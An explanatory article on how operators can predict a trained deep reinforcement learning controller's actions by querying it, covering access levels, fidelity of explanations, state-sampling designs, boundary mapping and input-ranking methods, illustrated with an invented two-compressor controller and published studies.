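# Predicting a deep reinforcement learning agent's behaviour by sampling its decisions

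## Predicting a learned policy from the outside

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated robot or a factory. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, that scores how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) expect such agents to run much of a 6G mobile network, including antenna tilt and transmission power.

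The people who supervise or work beside an agent of this kind (its operators) have to anticipate what it will do. With ordinary control software, they could read the rules or ask whoever wrote them, but nobody wrote the rules of a trained network. Operators can still experiment by presenting the agent with many situations, recording what it does, and summarizing the results in a form people can use.

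### States, actions and policies

OpenAI's primer *Part 1* distinguishes the state, a complete description of the environment at one moment, from the observation, the possibly partial description that the agent receives. A leak in a compressed-air system is part of its state even if no sensor detects it. Much of the literature uses "state" for both, which causes few problems as long as the agent observes everything that matters. An action is whatever the agent can do at one step. It may come from a short list (on, off) or a continuous range (a motor speed). The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with each successive step's reward multiplied by an additional factor of γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less.

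The policy is the function that maps what the agent observes to what it does. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, a = μ(s). A stochastic policy gives each action a probability, π(a | s), and the agent draws its action from those probabilities, so in the same state it might choose "on" nine times and "off" the tenth. A rollout is one recorded run of the agent in its environment, as a sequence of states and actions.

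Some policies also have memory. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a general scheme in which the agent keeps an internal state, updates it after each observation, and chooses its action from that state. A single observation therefore does not determine the action, so testers have to give such a policy a history of observations. Otherwise they may mistake the effects of memory for randomness.

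### A controller for two compressors

An invented example illustrates these terms. A factory stores compressed air in a tank. One compressor runs all the time and supplies 5 cubic metres a minute, and a second is on standby. Once a minute, a controller reads the tank pressure (6 to 8 bar) and the forecast demand for air (0 to 10 cubic metres a minute), then sets the second compressor to on or off. The controller's reward drops as electricity use rises, each time the second compressor starts, and whenever the pressure gets close to 6 bar.

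Suppose the trained controller turns the second compressor on when forecast demand is above 5 and pressure is below 7, and otherwise leaves it off. This rule is sensible because a full tank can cover a spell of high demand by itself. The operator, however, has only the network and does not know the rule.

The invented set-up is only slightly simpler than a real one. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained to run three 30-kilowatt compressors at a tool factory. Its inputs were pressure, forecast demand and the compressors' current levels, and its reward penalised energy use, excess pressure and frequent switching. In a replay of a representative day of the factory's data, it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. Its network has a memory component,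 which the invented controller lacks.

Why can the operator not simply look up the 7-bar threshold? OpenAI's primer includes code for a small policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. With two inputs and two outputs, that network holds 4,482 adjustable numbers: 192 in the first layer, 4,160 in the second and 130 in the last. To choose an action it multiplies the two readings by the first set of weights, squeezes the results into the range from −1 to 1, does the same again with the second set, and computes one score for "on" and one for "off". The figure 7 need not appear anywhere in the list. The threshold is a joint effect of thousands of weights, and training moved each weight only in whatever direction promised more return, with no pressure to keep the result legible. Vouros (2023), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this loss affects the engineers who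 build such systems as much as the people who use them. A printout of the weights would describe the policy completely and tell the operator nothing. (Mechanistic explanation tries to work out what the parts of the network compute, which is a different undertaking.)

### What the tester is able to read

How much a tester can learn from an experiment depends on what they can see after submitting a state. This can range from only the agent's action to all of the network's internals.

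| What the tester reads | In the compressor example | Black-box access? |
|---|---|---|
| The action | "On" | Yes |
| Action probabilities | "On" with probability 0.9 | No, but repeated queries can estimate them |
| Value estimates | The return the agent expects after "on" and after "off" | No |
| Gradients | How fast the score for "on" changes as pressure changes | No |
| Internal activations | The outputs of the 128 hidden units | No |

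Strict black-box access covers only the top row, where the tester supplies inputs and reads actions. GS and colleagues define their setting this way and explain that it is common because vendors protect their intellectual property by delivering a policy as a sealed program or remote service. The buyer sends observations and receives actions, but never sees the weights, activations or training reward. A telecom operator that runs equipment from several vendors may have to approve all of their control policies with only this access.

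The terms in the lower rows are less settled. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines grey-box access as a limited view of the model's internals, such as sampling probabilities or neuron activations. It defines white-box access as full access to weights, activations and gradients, with the freedom to retrain. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses nearly the same definitions. But *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has the logs and configuration of a deployed system but none of the model's internals. Because usage varies, a test report that lists what the tester read is more useful than one that gives only a colour label.

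Black-box access can also reveal some of what fuller access would. If a stochastic policy has no memory, a tester can estimate its action probabilities by submitting the same state 100 times and counting how often it chooses each action. When the true probability of "on" is 0.9, the estimate will typically be within about 3 percentage points. Gradients are harder to recover. If the action is a continuous motor speed, the tester can change the pressure reading slightly and see how much the speed changes. If the action is only "on" or "off", a small change nearly always has no effect, and the tester learns something only at the decision boundary, where a small change of input switches the action. Bezold and colleagues could compute gradients directly and average them over 800 randomly generated states because they had the whole network, which a buyer of a sealed controller would not have.

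### Three questions an operator may ask

"What will it do?" can mean several things. The operator may want to know what the agent will do now, in its current state. With black-box access, the operator can easily find out by submitting the state and reading off the action. Operators need to predict the action themselves when there is no time for a query, or when they know the state only roughly.

An operator may instead ask when the agent takes a particular action, such as starting the second compressor. The answer is a set of states, here the corner of the map where demand is above 5 and pressure is below 7. A single query cannot identify this set, so the tester has to query many states and generalise from the results.

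Or the operator may ask what the agent will do over the next half hour. The policy alone cannot settle that, because each action changes the state that the policy meets next. The probability of a rollout is a product over its steps,

P(rollout) = ρ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

where ρ gives the chance of each starting state and P describes how the environment responds. A prediction therefore needs a model of the tank as well as of the controller. Small errors add up too. Someone who predicts the controller correctly in 98% of minutes, with errors falling independently, gets 30 minutes in a row right only about 55% of the time.

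Research has covered these questions unevenly. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain an action, a sequence of interactions or the whole policy; "when do you perform action a?" belongs to the last group. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, pooled the categories of three surveys, including Saulières's, and counted 192 papers on whole policies, 105 on single actions and 11 on trajectories. The shortage of work on trajectories is a problem because looking ahead is a large part of an operator's job. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) adopts a scheme of situational awareness that rises from perceiving the current situation, to understanding the agent's present decision, to predicting its future behaviour. According to Vouros, operators must judge when to trust the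 agent and when to take over.

### Fidelity

Whatever the operator ends up with, whether a rule of thumb, a chart or a small decision tree, it is a model of the policy and can be wrong about it, as Jagtap (2026), in *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control*, points out. Fidelity measures how often it is right. Let g(s) be the action that the explanation predicts in state s, and let D be the sampling distribution, the rule that decides which states go to the policy and how often. For a deterministic policy,

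F(g; D) = Pr[ g(s) = π(s) ], with s drawn from D.

Testers estimate fidelity as the share of sampled states in which the predicted action matches the agent's. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for instance, fitted decision trees to 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes and computed fidelity on 20,000 held-out pairs.

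A fidelity figure has no meaning without D, the distribution of states over which it is measured. Suppose the operator of the two compressors has adopted the rule "the second compressor runs whenever forecast demand is above 5". The rule ignores pressure, so it fails exactly when demand is above 5 and the tank is at 7 bar or more. Even if the rule and the policy stay the same, fidelity changes with how often those states occur. On a quiet night, demand might exceed 5 in 10% of minutes, with the tank at 7 bar or more in a fifth of those. The rule is then wrong 2% of the time, so its fidelity is 98%. On a busy morning, demand might exceed 5 in 80% of minutes, with the tank that full in half of them, and fidelity drops to 60%. If the tester spreads states evenly over the whole range of pressure and demand, the rule is wrong in a quarter of them and its fidelity is 75%.

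On the quiet night, even the prediction "the second compressor never runs" would score 92%, since the controller turns it on in only 8% of minutes. A similar problem arose in *ReShap* (2026), which fitted simple models to game-playing agents and had to leave out one result each for the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner because the rollouts contained fewer than two distinct actions. A constant guess has perfect fidelity on such a sample but gives no information about when the agent would do something else.

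*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) distinguishes several reasonable choices of D: the states the policy itself encounters, the states a surrogate model (a simpler model fitted to copy the policy) would encounter if it controlled the agent, and states that someone has picked out as interesting. Each gives a different score. The surrogate's states differ from the policy's because one wrong action leads to a state the policy would not have reached, and the two diverge further from there. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) found that faithfulness also depends on the data used outside reinforcement learning. Simplified versions of neural networks were less faithful to the originals on unfamiliar data, including programming languages absent from training.

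If a policy is stochastic, the tester must also decide what counts as a match. When the policy picks "on" with probability 0.7, even a perfect account of it will predict the drawn action only 70% of the time. Many testers therefore compare the prediction with the policy's most likely action. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) made this comparison for a power-grid controller and found that a decision tree agreed in 78.3% of test states. Agreement rose to 99.9% when a match anywhere in the top three actions was enough. Either figure is fair if the reader knows which one it is, but an operator who has to anticipate the next switch will care more about the 78.3%.

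Fidelity is also separate from skill. Bewley recalls an experiment with driving agents in which medium-sized decision trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest trees, although the largest matched the original policy on more than 99.9% of unseen test cases. The medium-sized trees are better for someone who wants a replacement driver, but an operator who must keep using the original policy needs a copy that reproduces its mistakes.

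### Behaviour as a number

Fidelity scores an explanation one state at a time, but operators often worry about patterns of behaviour. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a music recommender that works well except that it answers 10% of all queries with *The Final Countdown*. Each choice of the song is defensible and only the frequency is wrong, so a method that explains one action at a time can't detect the problem. They argue that explanations of a whole policy miss it too, because these also cover everything the recommender does properly.

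They address this by defining behaviour as something measurable. A behaviour measure is any function m: Π → ℝ that takes a policy from the set of possible policies Π and returns a number, which is larger when the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. The definition is meant to capture that a behaviour consists of actions, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees, and has a limited scope. Most of their examples are averages over a fixed set of observations. To measure tailgating by a self-driving car, they take observations in which the car is close to the vehicle ahead and average the probability that the policy does *not* choose to slow down.

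The same method works for the compressors. The measure is the average probability of "on" over a fixed set of states with forecast demand above 5 and pressure at 7 bar or more. For the controller described above, the average is 0. A controller that wastes electricity by running the second compressor against a full tank would score closer to 1. Estimating this takes only black-box access, but Rachum and colleagues also want to differentiate their measures with respect to the network's weights, which takes white-box access. This would let them trace a behaviour back to the training that produced it. They propose ways to adapt three existing methods for this purpose but have not implemented any of them, so it is not yet known whether explanations built on behaviour measures help anyone.

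The definition of a behaviour measure covers more than averages over a fixed list of states. For a given factory, the number of times a day that the second compressor starts is a function of the policy, so it qualifies as a behaviour measure. But it cannot be computed from a fixed list of states, because it depends on how the tank responds to each start, so the tester has to run rollouts. Averages over a fixed list need less computation and are less noisy, but, like fidelity, they depend on which states are on the list. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If overtaking is measured only when the car ahead is 20 metres away, a policy that pulls out at 10 metres will seem hardly to overtake at all, even if it overtakes as often as one that pulls out at 20.

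## Choosing which states to sample

The rule "the second compressor runs whenever forecast demand is above 5" scored from 60% to 98%, depending on which states the tester counted. So the tester has to choose a sampling distribution first. They can construct states by setting every input to a chosen value, or let the agent run and collect the states it encounters. Most methods do one of these or combine the two.

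### Grids

The simplest made-up sample is a grid. The tester picks a range and a number of values for each input, then queries every combination. For the two compressors, ten values of pressure and ten of demand make 100 queries, and a chart of the chosen actions shows roughly where the controller switches. A grid is useful for finding out when the agent takes a given action because it covers the whole range, including states nobody has seen yet.

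The number of queries a grid needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, since d inputs at k values each need kᵈ queries. Nine inputs at ten values each need a billion queries, which take eleven and a half days at 1,000 queries a second. At twenty values each, they need 512 billion queries, which take sixteen years. Two values per input would need only 512 queries, but they would test only the corners of the range.

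A grid also wastes queries. If only two of the nine inputs affect the action, the billion queries cover only 100 combinations of those two and repeat each one ten million times. The grid can still miss faults between its points. Ten pressure values between 6 and 8 bar are about 0.22 bar apart, so a controller that misbehaves only between 7.4 and 7.5 bar would pass.

### Random and space-filling designs

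The usual alternative to testing every combination of input values is to draw each input at random from its range. Each query then uses a new value for every input, so few queries are wasted when some inputs turn out not to matter. The tester can also stop after any number of queries. But random points cluster in some places and leave gaps in others.

Space-filling designs aim to put points everywhere in the input space with as few gaps as possible (Yu and Joseph, 2026, *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs*). The best-known kind is the Latin hypercube. For n queries, the tester cuts each input's range into n equal slices and places the points so that every slice of every input holds exactly one. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025) gives an example with seven queries and three inputs. Each input takes seven different values, whereas a two-value grid would use eight queries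 to try only two values of each. According to the same review, a randomly generated Latin hypercube often fills the space poorly. For instance, seven points along the diagonal satisfy the rule but leave nearly all the rest of the space empty. Designers therefore add a second criterion, such as maximising the distance between the closest two points.

*Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (2022) recommends these designs for predicting the output at unsampled points, which is what an operator wants to do. But even with these designs, samples become sparse as the number of inputs grows. A thousand points spread over nine inputs are about as dense as a grid with two values per input.

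### Varying one input at a time

A shortcut that takes fewer queries is to hold the inputs at a baseline and vary them one at a time. Nine inputs at ten values each then need about 90 queries. Suppose a tester does this to the compressor controller from a baseline of demand 8 and pressure 7.5. Varying demand changes nothing, because the tank is full enough throughout. Varying pressure turns the second compressor on below 7 bar. The tester wrongly concludes that only pressure matters. From a baseline of demand 4 and pressure 7.5, the second compressor stays off in both sweeps, even though it runs in a quarter of the full range.

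The sweeps fail because the two inputs interact: the effect of each depends on the value of the other. Yu and Joseph note that a single one-at-a-time design measures only local sensitivity and cannot detect interactions. They trace a repair to Morris, who in 1991 proposed repeating the exercise from many random baselines. At each baseline x, the tester moves input i by a step Δ and computes its elementary effect,

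eᵢ(x) = [ y(x with input i moved by Δ) − y(x) ] / Δ,

where y could be 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". With nine inputs each baseline takes ten queries, so 100 baselines take 1,000. The tester then looks at the average effect of each input and at how much the effect varies between baselines. For the compressors, moving demand by 5 always crosses the threshold, but the action changes only at the half of the baselines where pressure is below 7. That disagreement is the sign of an interaction that the single sweep missed.

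Random baselines can leave large areas of the input space uncovered. Yu and Joseph's designs arrange the one-at-a-time moves so that together they fill the space. An ordinary space-filling design changes every input at once, so the tester must fit a model to find the effect of one input.

### Combinations that never occur

All these designs treat every combination of input values as possible, but real readings depend on one another. Suppose the compressor controller also received the pressure from a minute earlier, and the tank pressure could not change by more than 0.2 bar in a minute. If a tester drew both pressures independently and uniformly between 6 and 8 bar, 81% of the draws would be physically impossible.

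The network outputs an action even for impossible states, since it turns any list of numbers into an action. But training never rewarded or penalised those outputs, so they may follow no sensible pattern, and a rule fitted to the whole sample would mostly describe the agent's behaviour in states that cannot occur. The tester can discard states that break known physical limits, but this only works for limits that someone has written down. A failing sensor could still report impossible readings, such as 6 bar and then 8, and an operator may well want to know how the controller reacts. Testing this requires a separate sample with its own score.

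### Recorded rollouts

Rollouts avoid the problem because every state in them occurred, at least in the simulator. The tester needs only a log, which shows what the agent does in ordinary operation, with each situation appearing as often as it normally would.

However, rollouts show only the states that the agent brings about. A compressor controller that does its job keeps the pressure away from 6 bar, so its log contains almost no information about what it does near 6 bar, where the operator would most like to know. This problem gets worse as the agent improves. *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) found that the rollouts of a fully trained agent are nearly all alike in quality and offer less insight than a mixed collection. The central trade-off in choosing states is therefore between realism and breadth, since free sampling covers a wider range of states but includes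 many that the physical system never produces.

Logs kept during training are more varied, but they record the behaviour of earlier versions of the agent. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran 4,547 logged starting configurations of a car-parking agent with the final policy. Only 2% of the outcomes changed, but 71 of those changes were failures that the final agent no longer made, which was more than half of all the failures in the log.

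Because logs are long, testers often pick out the moments that matter. A common measure of a state's importance is the difference between the value of the best action and that of the worst,

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the return that the agent expects after taking action a in state s. Clifford F and colleagues multiplied this by a measure of how close the agent was to its goal, and averaged it over each rollout, to rank rollouts recorded throughout training. In a simulated moon landing, the five rollouts at the top of their ranking had an average reward of 207 and lasted 319 steps. The plain measure picked rollouts that averaged 117 and all ran to the 1,000-step limit. Their ranking is good at finding the agent's best performances. An operator who has to judge when to take over would learn more from the bad ones.

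### Starting or steering the agent somewhere new

A tester who has a simulator can combine realism with breadth by choosing where each rollout begins. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) defines a black-box test of a policy as setting the environment to an initial state, letting the agent run, and observing the outcome. This shows how the agent copes in a given situation. The result is misleading if that situation could not arise, and in a complicated simulator it can be hard to tell which starting states are reachable.

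*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by having the agent travel to the unusual state. Frost and colleagues run the agent in its training environment and pause it at a random moment. A second policy, the exploration policy, then controls the agent for a fixed number of steps and moves it to a part of the environment that it rarely visits. The original policy takes back control from there, and people watch a video of what the agent does. Because the exploration policy uses only ordinary actions, the environment can produce every state it reaches. Frost and colleagues call these states counterfactual because the video shows what the agent would do if it had ended up there.

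They tested the idea in a small grid world with four connected rooms. The agent had learned to reach its goal from the top-left room and usually failed when it started in the room used for testing. Online workers in the United States each watched ten videos of one type: random rollouts, rollouts containing the "critical" states where the agent most strongly favoured one action, or counterfactual rollouts. The random and critical videos all began in the top-left room, and none showed the agent in the test room.

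In one task, the workers saw the start of a rollout in the test room and chose which of three continuations was the agent's. The other two came from a policy that always succeeded and one that failed in a visibly different way. With ten participants per group, those who had watched counterfactual rollouts chose correctly 36.4% of the time, against 14.6% for critical states and 4% for random rollouts. The difference was statistically significant, but guessing would score 33.3%. So the main effect of the counterfactual videos was to keep people from being misled. The other groups had repeatedly watched an agent succeed, so they probably picked the continuation that succeeded.

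In the other task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed or fail from a given position in any of the four rooms. The counterfactual group scored 69.0%, the critical group 64.1% and the random group 63.2%, with no significant difference. Each of the two agents could succeed from only one room. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%, better than any group.

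Frost and colleagues acknowledge that they hand-coded their exploration policy to reach every part of a very simple world, that the participants had little experience of such agents, and that some participants assumed an agent that does well in one place does well everywhere. They also acknowledge that the method cannot help with states that the training environment never allows, or when the environment starts to respond differently everywhere.

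Later work has automated the search for revealing rollouts. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) presents REACT, which evolves starting positions over 40 generations. It keeps those whose rollouts differ most from the others in where they go, how much ground they cover and how sure the agent is of its actions. REACT places the agent directly at the start, so the state is no longer guaranteed to be reachable. The method's main measure, called fidelity, is how widely rewards vary between rollouts, not how well they match the agent's actions. On a simulated robot arm early in training, REACT's rollouts scored about 0.8, against 0.1 for random starts. Once the arm had finished learning, both scored about 0.17. This measure doesn't show whether people who watch these rollouts predict the agent any better than Frost's participants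 did.

### Editing one state by hand

Sometimes the operator wants to know what would have prevented a single event, such as the second compressor coming on at 3 a.m. The tester takes the state at that moment, changes one or two readings and queries the policy again. If the policy chooses a different action, the changed state is a counterfactual, in a narrower sense of the term than Frost and colleagues use.

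Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, edit the state systematically, for environments whose states consist of separate factors with discrete values. Their search finds the connected region around the state in which the action stays the same, and the smallest edits that change it. Suppose demand is 8 and pressure is 6.8, and the search moves demand in steps of 1 and pressure in steps of 0.1. The region contains the 50 states with demand from 6 to 10 and pressure from 6.0 to 6.9. The smallest edit that turns the compressor off is two steps up in pressure, to 7.0. The answer is exact because the search queries the policy itself rather than a fitted approximation.

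Which edit is smallest depends on the units, though. If pressure moved in steps of 0.01 bar, the pressure edit would take 20 steps, and lowering demand by three would become the smallest edit, even though the controller has not changed. Hand edits, like a grid, can also ignore how readings depend on each other. It is also easy to mistake a result that is accurate near one state for a rule about the whole range.

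### Synthesising states

Editing works when a state is a handful of readings. When the agent sees images, changing pixels one at a time gets nowhere, and a search straight over the pixels tends to end in noise that happens to trigger the action. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an early attempt at this problem, first trained a generative model, a network that produces new examples resembling its training data, on 10,000 frames from the agent's own play. It compresses each frame to 100 numbers and rebuilds the frame from them. They then searched over those 100 numbers for frames that met a chosen target, minimising

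E(x) = T(π(g(x))) + α R(x),

where g turns the numbers x into a frame, T scores the agent's response to that frame, and R penalises numbers far from those of typical frames. A target might be "the agent expects a low return whatever it does" or "one action is very good and another very bad". The question is therefore what kind of situation provokes a given response.

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must surface for air. Rupprecht and colleagues searched for frames in which the agent valued each action highly. They found frames with low oxygen for every action, even though "up" is the only sensible action when oxygen is low. They suspected that the agent had not learned to surface, and rollouts confirmed that suffocation was its main cause of death. They also trained a driving agent among careful pedestrians and searched for frames in which it expected a low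 return. The frames showed cars, traffic lights and junctions, but never an imminent collision with a person. The agent ran pedestrians over when it was moved to a simulator where they stepped out while looking at their phones.

The driving result also shows how a synthesised sample can mislead. The generative model had learned from an environment where people rarely walked in front of cars, so the missing collisions could have reflected a gap in the model as easily as a gap in the agent, and the second simulator was needed to tell which. Generated frames can also be wrong in smaller ways. Rupprecht and colleagues tested their model's accuracy by letting the agent play while it saw only rebuilt frames. In Pong it scored 14, the same as with real frames, but only after they trained the model to emphasise the details that the agent relied on. A standard version of the model tended to leave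 the ball out, and the score fell to −8. In Q*bert even the improved model cut the score from 64 to 31. Most generated frames were new, with 73% differing from the nearest training frame in more than a fifth of their pixels, but the game may not be able to produce every new frame. The search also needs gradients and, for targets like these, value estimates, so a buyer of a sealed controller could not run it.

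Xu and colleagues use a generative model more cautiously. It learns from the training log how the environment and the agent behave, then generates whole episodes from a proposed starting configuration. They use these episodes only to choose which configurations to run in the real simulator, so an error in the model can waste a run but can't add a false failure to the results. With the same number of simulator runs, the best versions of their method found 22% to 79% more new failures than the best competing method, depending on the task.

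### Spending queries where decisions matter

A tester can learn more from a fixed number of queries by using earlier results to choose the next state. One approach concentrates on the places where the action changes. At demand 8, the tester queries the compressor controller at 6 bar ("on") and at 8 bar ("off"), then at the midpoint, and keeps halving the interval that contains the switch. Twelve queries locate the threshold to within 0.002 bar, while twelve evenly spaced ones leave a gap of 0.18 bar. Halving assumes a single switch between the two ends, so it would miss a small region of "on" surrounded by "off". Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, tested a method that also concentrates queries near boundaries, using artificial policies with two inputs and smooth, orderly boundaries. With 1,000 queries, the reconstructed policy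 disagreed with the original in 0.5% of states, compared with 11.9% when the queries were spread at random. On policies without such regularity, 22,000 queries still left an error of 18.6%. Pokou rightly measured the errors on a separate sample of 100,000 states, since results from states clustered around the boundary are a poor guide to how often predictions will be right in use.

Another approach asks where a wrong action would do harm. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, assume that the tester has a model of the environment with a finite number of states, and a safety condition such as "pressure never falls below 6 bar". The policy itself stays a black box and must be deterministic. The method runs in a loop:

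1. For every state, compute the highest and the lowest probability of staying safe, over everything the agent might do in states where nobody has queried it yet.
2. If even the lowest probability meets the required level, mark the state safe. If even the highest falls short, mark it unsafe.
3. Rank the states by how much the choice of action matters: the best chance of staying safe after the best action, minus the best chance after the worst action.
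4. Query the policy in the top-ranked states.
5. Delete from the model the actions that the agent did not choose there, and return to step 1. Stop when the two probabilities nearly agree everywhere or the budget runs out.

For the compressors, a nearly full tank with low demand ranks low because it is safe for the next minute whatever the controller does. A tank at 6.1 bar with high demand ranks near the top. If the controller outputs "off" there, the states that lead to it move up the ranking, and the next round of queries tests them to find how far back the danger begins.

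Pranger and colleagues tried the method on a grid world of 196 states with lava surrounded by slippery tiles. After 33 queries, it had classified every state, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. Choosing queries at random with the same model meant querying almost every state. In a drone task with 25,517 states, the method found 775 states from which the policy for the strongest wind setting was unsafe even though a safe course existed. For an Atari skiing game with about 2.2 million states, the team grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but the guarantee no longer held because an untested state can differ from the tested states in its group.

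The guarantee also holds only if the operator has a correct model of the environment, and many do not. Where such a model exists, using it to choose states has an advantage over ranking them by the agent's own value estimates, as Clifford F and colleagues do. An agent that has not learned that hitting pedestrians is bad will not treat the moments before a collision as especially important, so the ranking would skip them.

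States chosen to probe one policy may also be poorly suited to the next, which matters when comparing successive versions of a controller. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a set of policies to select test states, favouring states that are solvable, varied and generally difficult. All of these methods choose states for a particular purpose, and the resulting sample may not be enough for another. The 33 queries in the lava world established where the agent was safe but left its action unknown in most of the other 163 states, so an operator who has to anticipate routine behaviour would still need to sample those.

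## Mapping where the action changes

An operator who knows an agent's decision boundary can predict its action in nearly every state. For the invented compressor controller, the boundary consists of two straight lines, one at 7 bar for demand above 5 and one at a demand of 5 for pressure below 7. Pokou builds a general theory on the idea that, for a given policy, only the boundaries between actions determine how the state space divides into regions. The theory assumes orderly boundaries, such as the threshold rules that are optimal in many inventory and queueing problems. Training doesn't guarantee that a neural network's boundaries will be orderly, so the tester has to check their shape as well as find them.

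One way to find where the agent's action changes is to sweep inputs across their range and plot the action. Another is to start from a single decision and search outwards until the agent chooses a different action.

### Sweeps and heat maps

Varying one input from a single baseline can miss interactions, so the tester repeats the sweep at several values of a second input. At 6.5 and 6.9 bar, the compressor controller's action changes from "off" to "on" at a demand of 5. At 7.1 bar, it stays "off" at every demand tested, so the pressure threshold lies between 6.9 and 7.1 bar.

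A heat map can show how the action depends on two inputs, with one input on each axis and colour for the action. *Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning* (Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) includes such maps for simulated delivery drones that climb or descend through layers of city traffic. The drones had to stay at least 50 metres from other aircraft horizontally, or 7.62 metres vertically. One axis was the time until the closest approach to the most urgent other aircraft, and the other was the predicted horizontal distance at that moment. The colour showed the average action the drones selected in the simulation.

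An agent that controlled only its vertical speed had a sharp line in its map at 50 metres, and it flew differently depending on whether a conflict was coming. The maps of three other agents, which could also change their horizontal speed, heading or both, had no such line. Groot and colleagues explain that these agents could influence the distance of closest approach, and that they started to manoeuvre before any conflict existed, although they were not rewarded for doing so.

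The explanation is reasonable, but the maps alone do not establish it. The agents also received a yes-or-no input that signalled a conflict, and a conflict required a predicted distance below 50 metres. The two inputs vary together in recorded flights, so the sharp line could come from either. A hand-built sweep that switched the signal while holding the distance fixed would separate their effects. Averaging can also blur a sharp boundary. Each agent received data on up to five aircraft, and if the boundary sits at a different distance for each traffic pattern, it will look blurred on a map that averages over all of them.

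In *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, Hamm (2026) used action heat maps to show people where the agents change course, and tested the maps along with two other kinds of explanation on 26 participants.

### The compressed-air study

Bezold and colleagues ran sweeps on controllers much like the invented one. They trained the controllers in a simulation based on about two weeks of measurements from a tool factory. The simplest controller ran one variable-speed compressor and received a demand forecast for the next 5 seconds. The others ran three compressors, two variable-speed and one that could only be on or off, and received one, three or five forecast values, reaching up to 25 seconds ahead.

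The team ran the sweep at fixed pressures of 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.3 bar. At each pressure, they raised the forecast demand in even steps from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. They fed every combination into the network without running the simulation and plotted the compressor output it selected.

With one compressor, the output rose smoothly with demand, but with three, the curves had jumps. Bezold and colleagues interpret these jumps as the thresholds at which the agent brings in another compressor, as conventional scheduling also does.

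The jumps are the part an operator can use, since they indicate how much demand it takes to start the next machine. Their cause is less certain. A network of this kind computes a continuous function, so it cannot produce a true jump by itself. Its output may climb very steeply between two neighbouring points of the sweep, or the jump may arise where the system converts a continuous setting for the fixed-speed machine into "on" or "off", which Bezold and colleagues suggest happens at around 50%. A finer sweep around each jump would show which explanation is correct.

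The choice of pressures limits what an operator can learn from the curves. Four of the five pressures are at or above the system's upper limit of 8 bar, and the controller stayed within that limit when the team replayed a factory day, so most of the sweep covers states that the controller avoids. This was partly deliberate. The team wanted hand-made, often extreme inputs that would expose an unreasonable reaction, which is a sensible safety check. Someone who needs to know when the next compressor will start during normal operation would want the same curves at normal pressures.

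The inputs held fixed during a sweep also matter. The controller reads the current level of each compressor, but Bezold and colleagues do not report the levels they used. A controller may well switch at a different demand when a machine is idle than when it is already running. Their formula for a swept state also includes only one demand value, although two of the controllers read several forecast values. The thresholds could shift depending on whether the later forecasts rose along with the first.

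### Ranking the inputs

Sweeps handle one or two inputs at a time. To compare all of them, Bezold and colleagues used two other probes that give each input a score. One was the average gradient,

G_j = (1/N) Σᵢ | ∂π(sᵢ) / ∂s_j |,

which measures how steeply the output changes when input j changes slightly, averaged over N = 800 random states. Pressure came first for every controller. For the single compressor, hardly anything else mattered. With three compressors the first forecast value gained a little, while the later forecasts and the compressor levels stayed low.

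An average gradient can miss a threshold. Suppose the output rises by half its range within a band that covers a thousandth of an input's range, and is flat elsewhere. If we sample 800 states at random, there is a 45% chance that none falls inside the band. The input would then score zero, even though it determines when a compressor starts.

The other probe was SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. Saulières describes its use on a policy, with the state as the input and the action as the output. SHAP starts from the average output over a set of background states. It then replaces the background values with those of the state in question, one input at a time, and records how much the average moves at each step. Because the order matters, it averages over all possible orders:

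φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f_{S∪{j}}(s) − f_S(s) ].

Here F is the set of all inputs, the sum runs over every subset S of F that leaves out j, and f_S(s) is the average output when the inputs in S take their values from s and the rest take theirs from the background.

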